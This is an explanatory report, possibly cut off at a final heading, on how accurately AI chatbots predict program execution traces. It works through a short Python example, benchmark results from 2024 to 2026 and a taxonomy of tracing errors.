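# How Reliable Are Chatbot Explanations of What a Program Does?

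## What is a program trace, and how does a chatbot produce one?

A program trace is a step-by-step record of a program's execution. It shows which line the computer reached at each step and the values the program held there. Programmers read traces to find out why code misbehaves, and teachers have beginners write them by hand to learn what a computer does with each line. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's answers to questions about code, notes that novices can find both tracing and writing code hard.

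Many learners now ask chatbots to trace programs for them. They paste in a short program, name an input and ask what happens, and the reply often reads like a trace, with a value for every variable at every step. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models, which produce text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. A language model can write a full account of a program's run without the program being run. The account may be correct, but it may also include a value the program never held or end in an output the program never gives.

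### A small program and its trace

The following function, in the programming language Python, is short enough to follow without any experience of programming.

```
def count_groups(s):
    count = 0
    for i in range(1, len(s)):
        if s[i] != s[i-1]:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

A function is a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result. The input here is `s`, a piece of text, which programmers call a string. `count` and `i` are variables, which are labels for values that can change as the program runs.

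The function first sets `count` to 0. The `for` line starts a loop that repeats the indented lines below it, giving `i` a new value each time. Those values come from `range(1, len(s))`, where `len(s)` is the number of characters in the string. A range stops just before its end value. In Stanford's *Python range() Function*, for example, `range(5)` yields 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. `s[i]` is the character at position `i`. Python counts positions from zero, so the last character is at the length minus one, and MOOC.fi's *Working with strings*, from an online programming course, warns that people commonly go one position too far. `!=` means "is not equal to". Each pass through the loop compares one character with the character to its left and adds 1 to `count` if they differ. When the loop ends, the function returns `count`.

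Suppose the input is "aabbbc". It has six characters, at positions 0 to 5, and `i` takes the values 1 to 5.

| `i` | `s[i-1]` | `s[i]` | Do they differ? | `count` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the loop | | | | 0 |
| 1 | a | a | no | 0 |
| 2 | a | b | yes | 1 |
| 3 | b | b | no | 1 |
| 4 | b | b | no | 1 |
| 5 | b | c | yes | 2 |

The function returns 2.

Each row of the table shows a program state, which is the values of all variables at one moment. For example, after the pass with `i = 2`, the state is `s = "aabbbc"`, `i = 2` and `count = 1`. An intermediate state is the state at a chosen point before the program ends.

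The table also shows the program's control flow, which O'Reilly's *Control Flow Statements* defines as the order in which the code executes. Conditions, loops and function calls control that order. With "aabbbc", the line that adds 1 runs on two of the five passes. A line-by-line trace of the same call has 15 steps: one for `count = 0`, six visits to the `for` line (five that assign a new `i` and one that ends the loop), five comparisons, two additions and the return. The table combines these into one row per pass.

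A recorded trace is one that a tool captures while the program actually runs. Python comes with such a tool, and its documentation page, *trace*, describes an option that displays each line as the computer executes it. This shows the control flow but not the values. Other tools, such as the teaching website Python Tutor, also show the variables at each step.

Researchers collect recorded traces in bulk by adding reporting statements to the code. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), a project that builds training data for language models, inserted 15 to 25 of these statements into each program. Each statement printed a structured note when the program reached it, such as the value of a variable, the branch taken, or the start of another loop pass. The researchers ran each file three times with identical random-number settings and discarded programs that behaved differently between runs, which left 1.3 million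 pairs of program and trace. They repeated the runs because a recorded trace holds only for the run that produced it, and a program that depends on chance or the clock may behave differently next time. `count_groups` depends only on its input, so "aabbbc" has exactly one correct trace.

### What the code is for and what it does

Someone who reads only the function's name would expect it to return 3 for "aabbbc", because the string contains three groups of identical letters, "aa", "bbb" and "c". The function returns 2. The mismatch comes from confusing what the code is meant to do, what it does in general, and what it does on this input.

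The function counts the places where a character differs from the one before it, so it returns 2 for "aabbbc", which has three groups. For any non-empty string, the result is one less than the number of groups. The two counts match only for an empty string, where both are 0. Whether this is a bug depends on what the author intended, which can't be determined from the code alone. If the author wanted the number of changes, the only problem is the function's name. The name is evidence that somebody wanted a count of groups, and an exercise sheet or a comment might confirm it.

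Research on how people learn programming makes a similar distinction. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) uses the Block Model, a scheme by the education researcher Carsten Schulte, in which understanding a program requires knowing its text, its behaviour as it runs and its purpose. The scheme applies to every scale from a single element of the code to the whole program. A student can know what `count_groups` is for but be wrong about how it behaves, or trace it correctly without knowing its purpose.

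The difference matters to a learner. "It counts the groups of repeated letters" may be a good answer about the function's purpose, but a student who wants to know why the function fails a test needs the answer 2, because a description of the purpose will hide the fault.

Language models can also slip from describing what a program does to describing what its wording suggests. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to explain a program's execution and warns that the code could have bugs "making it NOT do what the names suggest". Misleading text inside programs has caused this kind of error. In one case from *CodeCrash* (2025), researchers added print statements to a small function, including one that falsely described a variable as dormant. The model Qwen2.5-72B went through the code step by step and listed the messages, but was still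 misled by them. *CodeCrash* attributes the error to the model relying too much on natural-language cues and ignoring what the code did. The case shows that such errors can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often they happen today, because the model is now old and a planted falsehood is more misleading than a function name that overstates what the function does.

### Predicted traces

A predicted trace is a trace that a language model writes from the source code and the input without running the program. It can match the recorded trace in every row. If it contains steps, values or output that do not occur in the real run, it is a hallucinated trace, from "hallucination", the common term for fluent but false output from a language model.

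The explanation below is constructed for illustration; no chatbot produced it.

> The function counts the groups of repeated letters. At i = 1 it finds the first group, "aa", so count becomes 1. At i = 2 the letter changes from a to b, so count becomes 2. At i = 3 and i = 4 the letter is still b, so count stays at 2. At i = 5 the letter changes to c and count becomes 3. The function returns 3.

Here are its values beside the true ones.

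| `count` after | `i = 1` | `i = 2` | `i = 3` | `i = 4` | `i = 5` | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trace | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Constructed explanation | 1 (first wrong step) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The first wrong step is the earliest point at which a predicted trace differs from the recorded one. Here it is at `i = 1`, where the explanation adds 1 to `count`. The characters at positions 0 and 1 are both "a", so the condition is false and `count` should stay at 0. The explanation handles every later comparison correctly, adding 1 only at `i = 2` and `i = 5`, but all its later values are wrong because they include the extra 1. A reader who started checking at `i = 2` would find no mistake in the reasoning, and the total matches both the function's name and the number of groups visible in the string.

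The style of an explanation does not show whether it is based on a real run of the program. For *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, researchers gave a language model the recorded trace of a real run and told it to describe the steps in plain prose without mentioning the trace. The resulting text reads much like an explanation written without running the program.

A list of steps also does not prove that the model worked through those steps to reach its answer. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) points out that a model may simulate the updates one by one, derive a shortcut formula or recognise a familiar algorithm, and that accuracy alone does not show which method it used. For `count_groups`, a shortcut would be to count the groups and subtract one. Relying on a familiar algorithm would be riskier, because a standard exercise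 with this name ought to return 3.

### Answering at once, reasoning first, or running the code

A chatbot given `count_groups` and "aabbbc" can answer immediately, write out intermediate work before it answers, or call a tool that runs the code. Only running the code shows what the program does. The other two methods produce predictions, which differ in quality.

When a model answers at once, it writes the result near the start, so any steps it writes afterward can't affect that result.

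Reasoning mode is a setting in which the model writes out intermediate work before it answers. The model predicts new text partly from what it has already written, so if it records that `count` is still 0 after `i = 1`, it can use that value at `i = 2`. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* tested models without tools on output prediction (stating what a program returns or prints for a given input) and on predicting intermediate states inside and just after a loop. The models did 33 to 55 percentage points better with reasoning on. But the intermediate work is also predicted text, so if the model writes 1 where the program would hold 0, nothing outside the model corrects the error.

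The user often cannot inspect this work. OpenAI says that its models produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of "reasoning tokens" before a response, and that developers who use the models through its programming interface cannot see them. The steps in a visible reply are therefore separate text from the hidden work.

It is also hard to know whether the chatbot did any such work. *Reasoning*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its model-testing software, lists the settings of current models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra always have reasoning switched on. Claude Sonnet 5 lets developers turn it off, and Mistral's reasoning models leave it off unless a developer turns it on. With the GPT-5.6 models, even a high setting only limits how much reasoning the model can do, and it may do none on prompts it rates as easy, which could well include a six-line function.

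A code execution tool runs code for a chatbot and returns the real result. The model writes a request that contains code, a separate, sealed-off computer runs it, and the result comes back as text for the model to use in its reply. Google's *Code execution* gives an example in which Gemini is asked for the sum of the first 50 prime numbers. Gemini describes its plan and writes a short program, the tool runs the program and returns 5117, and Gemini reports that number. Google's format labels the model's text, the code it submits and the result of running it separately, so software can distinguish a result that came from running the code from one the model predicted. Whether a learner can do the same depends on how much of this the chat window displays.

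A model that has the tool may not use it. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude first assesses whether running code would help. It runs code for long calculations, for "algorithm execution or simulation" and when the user explicitly asks, but answers simple arithmetic and factual questions directly. If asked to explain a short function, it might or might not run code. For borderline cases, Anthropic suggests wording such as "run code to verify this", and OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* recommends asking for "the python tool" by name. Gemini's tool runs only Python, so it cannot run a learner's Java program as written.

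Even a real run shows only what the code was set up to report. Anthropic's tool returns whatever the program printed, any error messages and a return code for success or failure. If the code prints the result of `count_groups("aabbbc")`, the printed output is the single number 2. The tool returns the values of `count` during the loop only if the model adds lines to print them. Without those lines, a reply can contain a real output alongside a predicted trace of how the program reached it.

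## How often do chatbots get a program's behaviour wrong?

The error rate depends mostly on how hard the program is to follow and on whether the model reasons before it answers. On short Python functions, the best models of late 2025 got about 99% of outputs right. On longer runs of mostly hard contest programs, the strongest model in an October 2026 test got 77% right with reasoning on and 33% with reasoning off. These figures are for models working without tools. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Codoku* that a system that can run the code can get the right answer with a few tool calls, without understanding the program.

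### How researchers test output prediction

Output prediction is easy to test, because researchers can run each program once and use the real result as the answer key.

The standard test is *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), which has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input. One function removes any letters "a" from the end of a string, then any letters "e" from the end of what remains. For the input "xxxxaaee", the first step removes nothing, because the string ends in "e", and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, wrongly answered "xxxx".

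The language model Code Llama wrote the functions, each built around one of Python's standard operations on strings, lists or dictionaries. Gu and colleagues then discarded functions that crashed, used randomness, or required user input or awkward arithmetic. They wanted problems that a good programmer could solve mentally in about a minute.

Scoring is all or nothing and depends only on the final answer. For `count_groups("aabbbc")`, a model that answered 3 would score zero even if its explanation were sensible, while one that answered 2 would get full marks even if it had invented every step. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the steps in a predicted trace are right.

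Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, tried to cover the steps of a run as well as its output. Their test, REval, has 3,152 problems in which a model must predict one of four things: whether a given line runs, a variable's value and type after a given line, which line runs next, or what the program outputs. The scores below are for GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the 15 models tested, and the average of all 15.

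| Question | GPT-4-Turbo | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Does this line run? | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| What does this variable hold? | 71.4% | 35.6% |
| Which line runs next? | 57.7% | 19.4% |
| What is the output? | 82.6% | 61.8% |

The top row should be discounted somewhat, because a guess will often be right on a yes-or-no question. The gap between the bottom two rows is more interesting, because it shows that models in 2024 could often state a program's output without being able to say which line came next. The scores themselves are now out of date.

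### Short functions: from 63% to 99%

In January 2024, GPT-4 correctly predicted 63% of the function outputs in the CRUXEval benchmark when it answered directly, and about 81% when prompted to work step by step. Even working step by step, it failed all ten attempts on 54 of the 800 functions.

Two years later, the best models had little room left to improve on the test. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, measured scores of 99.12% for GPT-5.2 and 99.10% for Gemini 3 Pro on 684 of the functions. Much smaller models have improved too. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a freely available model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to write down the variables after each block of code. In the main training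 stage, the model received no reward for any block after its first wrong step. After training, it scored 89.13% on CRUXEval and 91.77% on output questions from REval.

The same model scored 95.24% on the output-prediction task of *LiveCodeBench* (2024), which has 479 samples drawn from programming-contest sites. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems so that developers can test models on material outside their training data. CRUXEval does not, and its functions and answers have been public since 2024. Li and colleagues warn that each round of training makes it more likely that models have learned from such material.

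Researchers can test whether a high score reflects skill by keeping the programs and changing the inputs. Spiess and colleagues made ten new inputs for each function.

| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Programs with every output right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro did as well on the new inputs as on the old ones, which is good evidence that a strong model can reliably predict the output of short functions without having seen the answers. GPT-5.2 lost almost 20 percentage points on the new inputs. Its score also fell to about 76% when the researchers gave the variables unrelated names, and it fell similarly when they only added instructions to the prompt. GPT-5.2's 99% therefore applied only to the published test in its published wording, and something under 80% looks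 like a fairer estimate of what it could do in that experiment.

The models may have been familiar with the published questions, which would fit the pattern, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, declined less because it may be a compressed version of a larger one, and compression can make a model less prone to overfitting. They ran every model on its default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning, so the comparison might not show GPT-5.2 at its best.

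The last column matters to a learner who tries several inputs on one program. GPT-5 Nano was wrong on about 3% of inputs but made at least one mistake on 17% of the programs.

### Programs that crash

CRUXEval contains only functions that finish normally, but learners often ask about code because it fails. Spiess and colleagues separately collected the cases where new inputs made functions crash. Given CRUXEval's original prompt, which asks for an output and does not mention errors, Gemini 3 Pro named the right error in 49% of these cases and GPT-5.2 in 15%. In most of the other cases, the models did not predict any error.

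Most of this failure came from the prompt. After the researchers added an instruction to report any error, along with one example, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose to 98% and GPT-5.2's to 81%. A question such as "what does this print?" implies that the program prints something, and a model may answer as if it does. With a longer prompt that covered both errors and data types, however, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted errors in about 4% of the cases where it had previously given the correct value.

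### Longer runs and intermediate values

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, published in October 2026, presents a much harder test, with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Of the cases, 318 use contest problems that LiveCodeBench classes as hard, and 22 use difficult problems from another contest collection. Another 30 use textbook algorithms, such as sorting and graph search. The last 30 use different inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks.

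Each case has four tasks. In two of them, the model had to predict the program's final output, once for an input that gives a shorter run and once for an input that gives a longer run. The other two use the longer input and test the model on the program's state at a checkpoint, either partway through a loop or just after the loop ends. For these, the researchers added lines that print certain variables at the checkpoint and then stop the program, and the model had to predict what those lines would print.

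One of the contest programs reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a few running counts at each character. It prints 9 for the shorter input, "00110", and 251502 for the longer one, which is "01" repeated 501 times. The checkpoint inside the loop comes after 501 passes, when three of the variables hold 63250, 500 and 500. A model must give all three values correctly to score.

The researchers tested seven settings across four models. The "off" settings used each provider's lowest reasoning option, which for GPT-5.6 Sol was minimal reasoning, so that model may still have done some reasoning.

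| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
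| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages exclude the 49 of 11,200 requests that returned no reply. Counting those as wrong would lower the figures by less than one percentage point.

With high reasoning, every model did best on the shorter run, worse on the longer run and worst on the intermediate states. The models also differed much more on the states than on the short outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B were 11 points apart on shorter runs and 49 points apart on the state inside the loop, so comparing them only on short outputs would give little warning of the larger gap.

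The textbook algorithms are the part of the benchmark closest to coursework. Across all four tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.5% on them with high reasoning and 20.0% with reasoning off. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 83.3% and 8.3% in the same settings. At the other extreme, almost every prediction about the NetworkX routine was wrong. The best setting got 6 of 120 predictions right, and the other six settings got none.

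### Does a longer run cause more errors?

The shorter and longer runs use the same code, so the researchers could compare them in pairs. There were 2,397 pairs across the Python programs and all seven settings. The model was right only on the shorter run in 528 pairs and only on the longer run in 147. Accuracy was therefore about 16 percentage points lower on the longer runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 20. Among the high-reasoning settings alone, the counts were 339 and 26.

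The researchers warn that this does not isolate the length of the trace. A different input can also send the program down other branches, produce larger numbers or require a longer answer, and any of these could cause mistakes. The checkpoint tasks also add reporting code and ask for several values in a fixed format. The researchers kept one answer per task and did not repeat the questions, so some changes in each direction may be due to chance.

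They also looked for a more specific cause. A program that holds a lot of data over many steps gives a model more to keep track of. To measure this they used "cumulative state load", which adds up the size of the program state at every step:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |S_t|$$

Here $|S_t|$ is the size of the state at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. In an early analysis of the Python programs, a higher load was associated with more errors in 14 of 15 combinations of model setting and program collection. But that analysis combined the four tasks, which differ in difficulty for reasons other than load.

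The link between load and errors disappeared in a later analysis that adjusted for the task, the model setting, the program collection, the length of the run and the largest state reached. Doubling the load then multiplied the odds of an error by 0.86 (95% interval 0.73 to 1.01), whereas the figure should be above 1 if load added to errors in its own right. This does not prove that load is harmless, because load and run length are so closely correlated (0.93) that the data can hardly separate their effects. The number of branches in the code did not consistently predict errors either.

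Spiess and colleagues found a related pattern in short functions, where models were less accurate on average when a run involved more decisions. They counted each pass through a loop and each condition as a decision, so `count_groups("aabbbc")` involves ten, two for each pass. Across the 14 models, average accuracy was 59% on runs with at most one decision and 34% on runs with more than 27. But 11 of the 14 were small open models, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline.

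### Code from real projects

Contest programs are hard because of their algorithms, but professional code is often hard for other reasons, such as functions that call other functions and variables that hold large structured objects. To test this, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues built 1,200 problems from widely used Python projects and older tests such as CRUXEval (*Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, 2025).

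They sorted the problems with nine measures of complexity, including nesting, calls to outside libraries and the number of variables. A problem counted as complex if it was in the top quarter on at least six of the nine, and as simple if it was in the bottom quarter on at least six. They dropped the unclear cases. None of the programs from the older tests qualified as complex.

To limit costs, the researchers ran five models, each in a stronger and a weaker reasoning version, on 500 of the problems. On average, the models predicted the output correctly for 72.3% of simple problems and 36.1% of complex ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 78.4% and 44.4%. Strict marking explains little of the drop, since giving partial credit raised the average on complex problems only to 40.2%.

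On a subset of 200 problems, they also asked which branches the program took and what values its loops used. Average accuracy on branches was 71.5% for simple problems and 22.9% for complex ones. For loops it was 41.1% and 20.2%. The loop figure for simple code matters because a step-by-step explanation consists largely of such values. Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the simple loop problems completely right, compared with 78.4% on simple outputs, though one wrong loop made the whole problem wrong.

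Gemini 3 Pro scored 78% on "simple" code here and 99% on CRUXEval, perhaps because the simple group is broader and includes contest-style programs with more difficult algorithms. Liu and colleagues also marked an answer wrong if its type was wrong, such as the number 0 where the program returned the text "0". They use "simple" by professional standards, and some of the programs would be hard for a beginner.

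### How much does reasoning mode help?

The October 2026 benchmark and the study of real-world code seem to disagree about how much reasoning mode helps. The October benchmark found a gain of 33 to 55 points, while Liu and colleagues found an average gain of only about 5. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 52.8% to 55.4% on output prediction.

The prompts probably explain much of this. The October benchmark asked only for the output, so a model with reasoning off had to answer without writing out any steps. Liu and colleagues told every model to execute the code step by step and gave a worked example, so even their non-reasoning models could write out intermediate values first. For two of the five models, they also compared high reasoning with low reasoning rather than with no reasoning. The codebases differed as well, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

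Earlier results show the same pattern. GPT-4 had no separate reasoning mode in the CRUXEval tests, and a step-by-step prompt alone raised its score by about 18 points. Visible steps seem to add little when a model has already reasoned at length. In a small pilot for the October benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 24 of 36 predictions right both when it gave only the output and when it wrote a visible rationale first.

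The very low "off" scores therefore apply best to a chatbot that answers a learner immediately. A chatbot that works through the program first, visibly or not, should do considerably better.

### From test programs to a beginner's ten lines

Most of the October benchmark's programs are far more complex than those in a first course. Cyclomatic complexity, a common measure, is roughly the number of decision points in the code plus one. `count_groups` has one loop and one condition, so it scores 3. The median is 7.5 for the benchmark's textbook algorithms and 16 for its Python contest programs, which go as high as 212. Learners also tend to type short inputs rather than strings of 1,002 characters. The 77% and 65.5% scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot will fail on a beginner's exercise.

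CRUXEval is a closer match in length and difficulty. For a short Python program that runs without errors, a strong model that reasons first probably gives the wrong output in at most a few per cent of cases. This is an extrapolation, since a language model, not students, wrote CRUXEval's functions. The functions also don't read user input and don't usually have misleading names.

Two findings from the harder tests probably carry over to simpler programs. Models did worse without reasoning on the textbook algorithms as well as the contest programs, so the weakness is not confined to unusual code. Models also did worse at predicting intermediate values than final outputs in REval, in the October benchmark and on the simpler code that Liu and colleagues used. The size of this second gap is less certain for a current model on a ten-line program, because the October benchmark tested intermediate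 states only on its longer runs and the other two tests used older models.

Accuracy may also depend on the programming language, and most of these tests use Python. A small model that Qin and colleagues trained, with 7 billion parameters, scored 76.9% on CRUXEval but averaged 45.6% on output prediction in six other languages, including C++, C# and Ruby. The gap may be smaller for larger models.

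No output-prediction scores appear to have been published yet for the newest public models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Given the improvement since 2024, they are likely to beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but by how much is unknown. A learner using a free or fast version of a chatbot may get a weaker model, or less reasoning, than the settings at the top of these tables.

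## What kinds of mistakes appear in the traces?

When a reasoning model is wrong about what a program does, it has usually made a small mistake in one step, such as a wrong sum or a miscounted list. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, labelled about 1,400 failed traces by hand. They attributed nearly half to computation errors and only 34 to hallucination.

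### Regular, edge and invalid inputs

The study used 427 Python programs. Of these, 164 came from HumanEval+, a collection of programming exercises whose solutions average eight lines. The other 263 programs, which average 12 lines, were solutions to medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems.

Each program had five regular inputs, five edge inputs and two invalid ones. One regular input for a program that analyses nested brackets was `()((()))`. Its edge inputs included a string of 100 spaces and a string with 100 pairs of brackets inside another pair. One invalid call gave the program no input.

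The researchers tested four models from 2025 that reason before answering. They asked each model to write out how it reached the output, following the order of execution and the changes in the variables. The traces therefore resemble the explanations that learners ask for. When an input was invalid, the correct response was to recognise this.

| Model | Regular inputs | Edge inputs | Invalid inputs |
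|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97.7% | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.8% | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| All four | 94.1% | 89.2% | 91.5% |

These percentages pool the two collections, using the paper's counts of failures. (Its tables label o4-mini as "GPT-4o".)

The failure rate rose from 5.9% on regular inputs to 10.8% on edge inputs. For o4-mini, the best model on regular inputs, it nearly quadrupled. On regular inputs, the models failed less often on the HumanEval+ programs, which are closer to beginners' exercises, than on the LiveCodeBench programs (4.8% against 6.6%). On edge inputs, the two rates were almost equal (10.6% and 10.9%).

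The failures were also spread over many programs. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 8% of regular inputs, but it made at least one mistake on 100 of the 427 programs. On edge inputs, it made at least one mistake on 178 programs.

"Edge" inputs include both boundary cases, such as an empty string or a zero, and inputs that are very long or very large. The paper does not report the two kinds separately, but the types of error suggest that size caused more errors than boundary logic did. Computation errors account for about 70% of the increase in errors from regular to edge inputs, and misreadings of the input rose from 26 to 71. Indexing errors, which one might expect at boundaries, fell from 72 to 55. If size did matter more, a learner who tries an empty list may face less risk than the edge-input figures imply.

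### The nine categories

Three of the researchers independently labelled each failed trace, recording where it first differed from the real run and why the trace as a whole went wrong. Three others then reviewed the labels, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They created the categories by grouping similar failures, without starting from a fixed list.

| Category | All failures | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
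|---|---|---|---|
| Computation error | 670 (48%) | 189 (39%) | 481 (53%) |
| Indexing error | 127 (9%) | 38 (8%) | 89 (10%) |
| Misreported final output | 116 (8%) | 63 (13%) | 53 (6%) |
| Skipped statements | 113 (8%) | 50 (10%) | 63 (7%) |
| Lack of verification | 99 (7%) | 17 (3%) | 82 (9%) |
| Misread input | 97 (7%) | 50 (10%) | 47 (5%) |
| Control flow error | 89 (6%) | 12 (2%) | 77 (8%) |
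| Misjudged built-in function | 55 (4%) | 45 (9%) | 10 (1%) |
| "Hallucination" | 34 (2%) | 23 (5%) | 11 (1%) |
| Total | 1,400 | 487 | 913 |

I added up the totals from the paper's table, which covers only regular and edge inputs. Some differ from the paper's text. For example, control flow errors rank second in the text but seventh in the table. The table also leaves out 24 of the 1,424 failures that the paper counts elsewhere for these inputs.

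Computation errors include mistakes in arithmetic, counting and converting values between types. In one trace, Gemini calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8, and the mistake carried over into later results. In another, it received a list of 50 "a"s and 50 "b"s, counted 48 of each and gave the length as 96. Other errors occurred in calculations that few people could do mentally. Claude, for example, made a mistake when converting a 1 followed by 18 zeros into binary.

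An indexing error means using the wrong position or range of positions. On one program, Gemini treated the characters at positions 13 and 14 as identical when they differed, so it missed a change. The same mistake would give a wrong answer for `count_groups`, which also compares neighbouring characters.

A more surprising indexing error involved a loop over `range(-11, 0, -1)`. The third number is the step, so the range counts down from -11 for as long as the value is above 0. Because -11 is already below 0, the range is empty and the body of the loop never runs. Claude instead traced eleven passes, from -11 up to -1.

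Some traces are correct until the last line. Gemini carried out every intermediate step of one program correctly and reached the right string, "aaayyyaba", but wrote "aaayyyaab" when it joined the characters for the final answer. This kind of mistake, categorized as misreporting the final output, was the second most common on the HumanEval+ programs.

Other traces leave out a step. In one case of skipped statements, Gemini omitted lines inside a loop that updated a value, and the final result was wrong. In lack of verification, the missing step is a check. For example, a program that finds the largest prime factor of 13,195 should return 29, but Claude stopped at 2,639 without checking whether it was prime. That number does divide 13,195, but it is the product of 7, 13 and 29.

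The paper's example of misread input is a string of zeros and ones. The paper gives the correct length as 28 and reports that Gemini wrongly counted 26. But the printed string has 26 characters, so either two characters were lost in printing or Gemini was right.

A control flow error is a mistake about whether a condition is true. It can send the trace down the wrong branch or make a loop run too many or too few times. Gemini recorded the test `s[9] == s[8]` as true when it was false. DeepSeek-R1 got a loop's condition wrong and traced an extra pass, which gave the wrong return value.

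Models also get the results of Python's built-in functions wrong. Claude gave the wrong result for a program that used MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length code and is impractical to work out by hand. Models make mistakes with everyday functions too. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that applying `splitlines()` to the letter "A" followed by a line break would return two lines, "A" and an empty one, but Python returns only "A".

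Abdollahi and colleagues use the last category, "hallucination", only for results disconnected from the code's actual execution, though all 1,400 failures are hallucinated traces in the broad sense. In one example, Claude built a list of growing numbers correctly at first, then made up the large values. In another, Gemini claimed that a program would fail with a "Time Limit Exceeded" error, a verdict that programming-contest websites give to slow programs. The program may be slow, but it finishes with the correct output.

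The figure of 34 probably understates how much invented material a reader would see, because the categories describe why a trace went wrong. For example, Claude's eleven imaginary loop passes count as an indexing error, though a learner would see eleven made-up steps.

On the shorter HumanEval+ programs, misreading the input and misreporting the output together caused 23% of failures, compared with 11% on LiveCodeBench. A learner can check for both mistakes without understanding the code, by seeing whether the input in the explanation matches the original and whether the stated answer matches the last step.

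### Where the first wrong step falls

The labels for the first wrong step show what kind of line the model was tracing when it went wrong. Abdollahi and colleagues give these counts:

| Type of line | First wrong steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic statement, such as an assignment or arithmetic | 746 | 53% |
| `for` loop | 240 | 17% |
| `if` condition | 153 | 11% |
| `print` statement | 143 | 10% |
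| `while` loop | 117 | 8% |

More than half of the first wrong steps occur on basic statements, such as assignments. The paper does not report how often each type of line ran, so this does not prove that models find assignments harder than loops. If most of the steps in these programs were assignments, most of the errors would occur there even if every step were equally likely to go wrong.

Loops and conditions account for 510 first wrong steps, far more than the 89 control flow errors, because an error's location and cause are labeled separately. For example, the line `for i in range(1, len(s))` requires the length of a string, so a model that miscounts the characters makes a computation error on a loop line.

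A computation error can also make a trace follow the wrong branch. In another case from Hasanov and colleagues, a program counts how often a chosen letter appears in a text. If the count is even, a loop removes the letter, and if it is odd, the program deletes everything. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 for an input that would make the loop run. It chose "b" in "abbkebaniuuwrzvr" after counting four b's, but there are only three, so the program deletes everything and the loop never runs. Claude reasoned correctly about the branches but used the wrong count. Wrong branches are therefore likely to be more common in failed traces than the 89 control flow errors suggest.

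### How one slip spreads

Once a model gets one value wrong, it can apply the remaining lines correctly and still get every later value wrong, as in the constructed explanation of `count_groups`. Gemini's sum of 9 is a real example.

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, studied this in a more controlled setting with a model that Meta had trained on recorded traces. For each step, the model writes the line being executed and then the program state. The test programs repeatedly rearranged the values of five variables. Most failures on long programs began when the model wrote the wrong next line. It then calculated the state from that line, and all the later states were wrong too.

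When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, the model reached the right final state in 90% of runs with 128 rearrangements. Without this help, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 rearrangements. The model was therefore good at working out what each line did, and most of its wrong states came from using the wrong line. The experiment shows how a single error can spoil a long trace, but the percentages are a poor guide to chatbots because this was a specialised model on an artificial task.

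Most of the failed traces in the larger study probably follow this pattern of a small slip followed by steps consistent with it. The researchers did not count how many traces stayed consistent after the first wrong step, so this is an inference from the categories and examples. Some errors don't fit the pattern. A misreported output has no later steps to affect, and a trace with skipped statements has a gap instead of a wrong value.

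Readers will miss such errors if they check each step only against the previous one, so they also have to check the steps against the code and the original input.

### Did the models fail on simpler programs?

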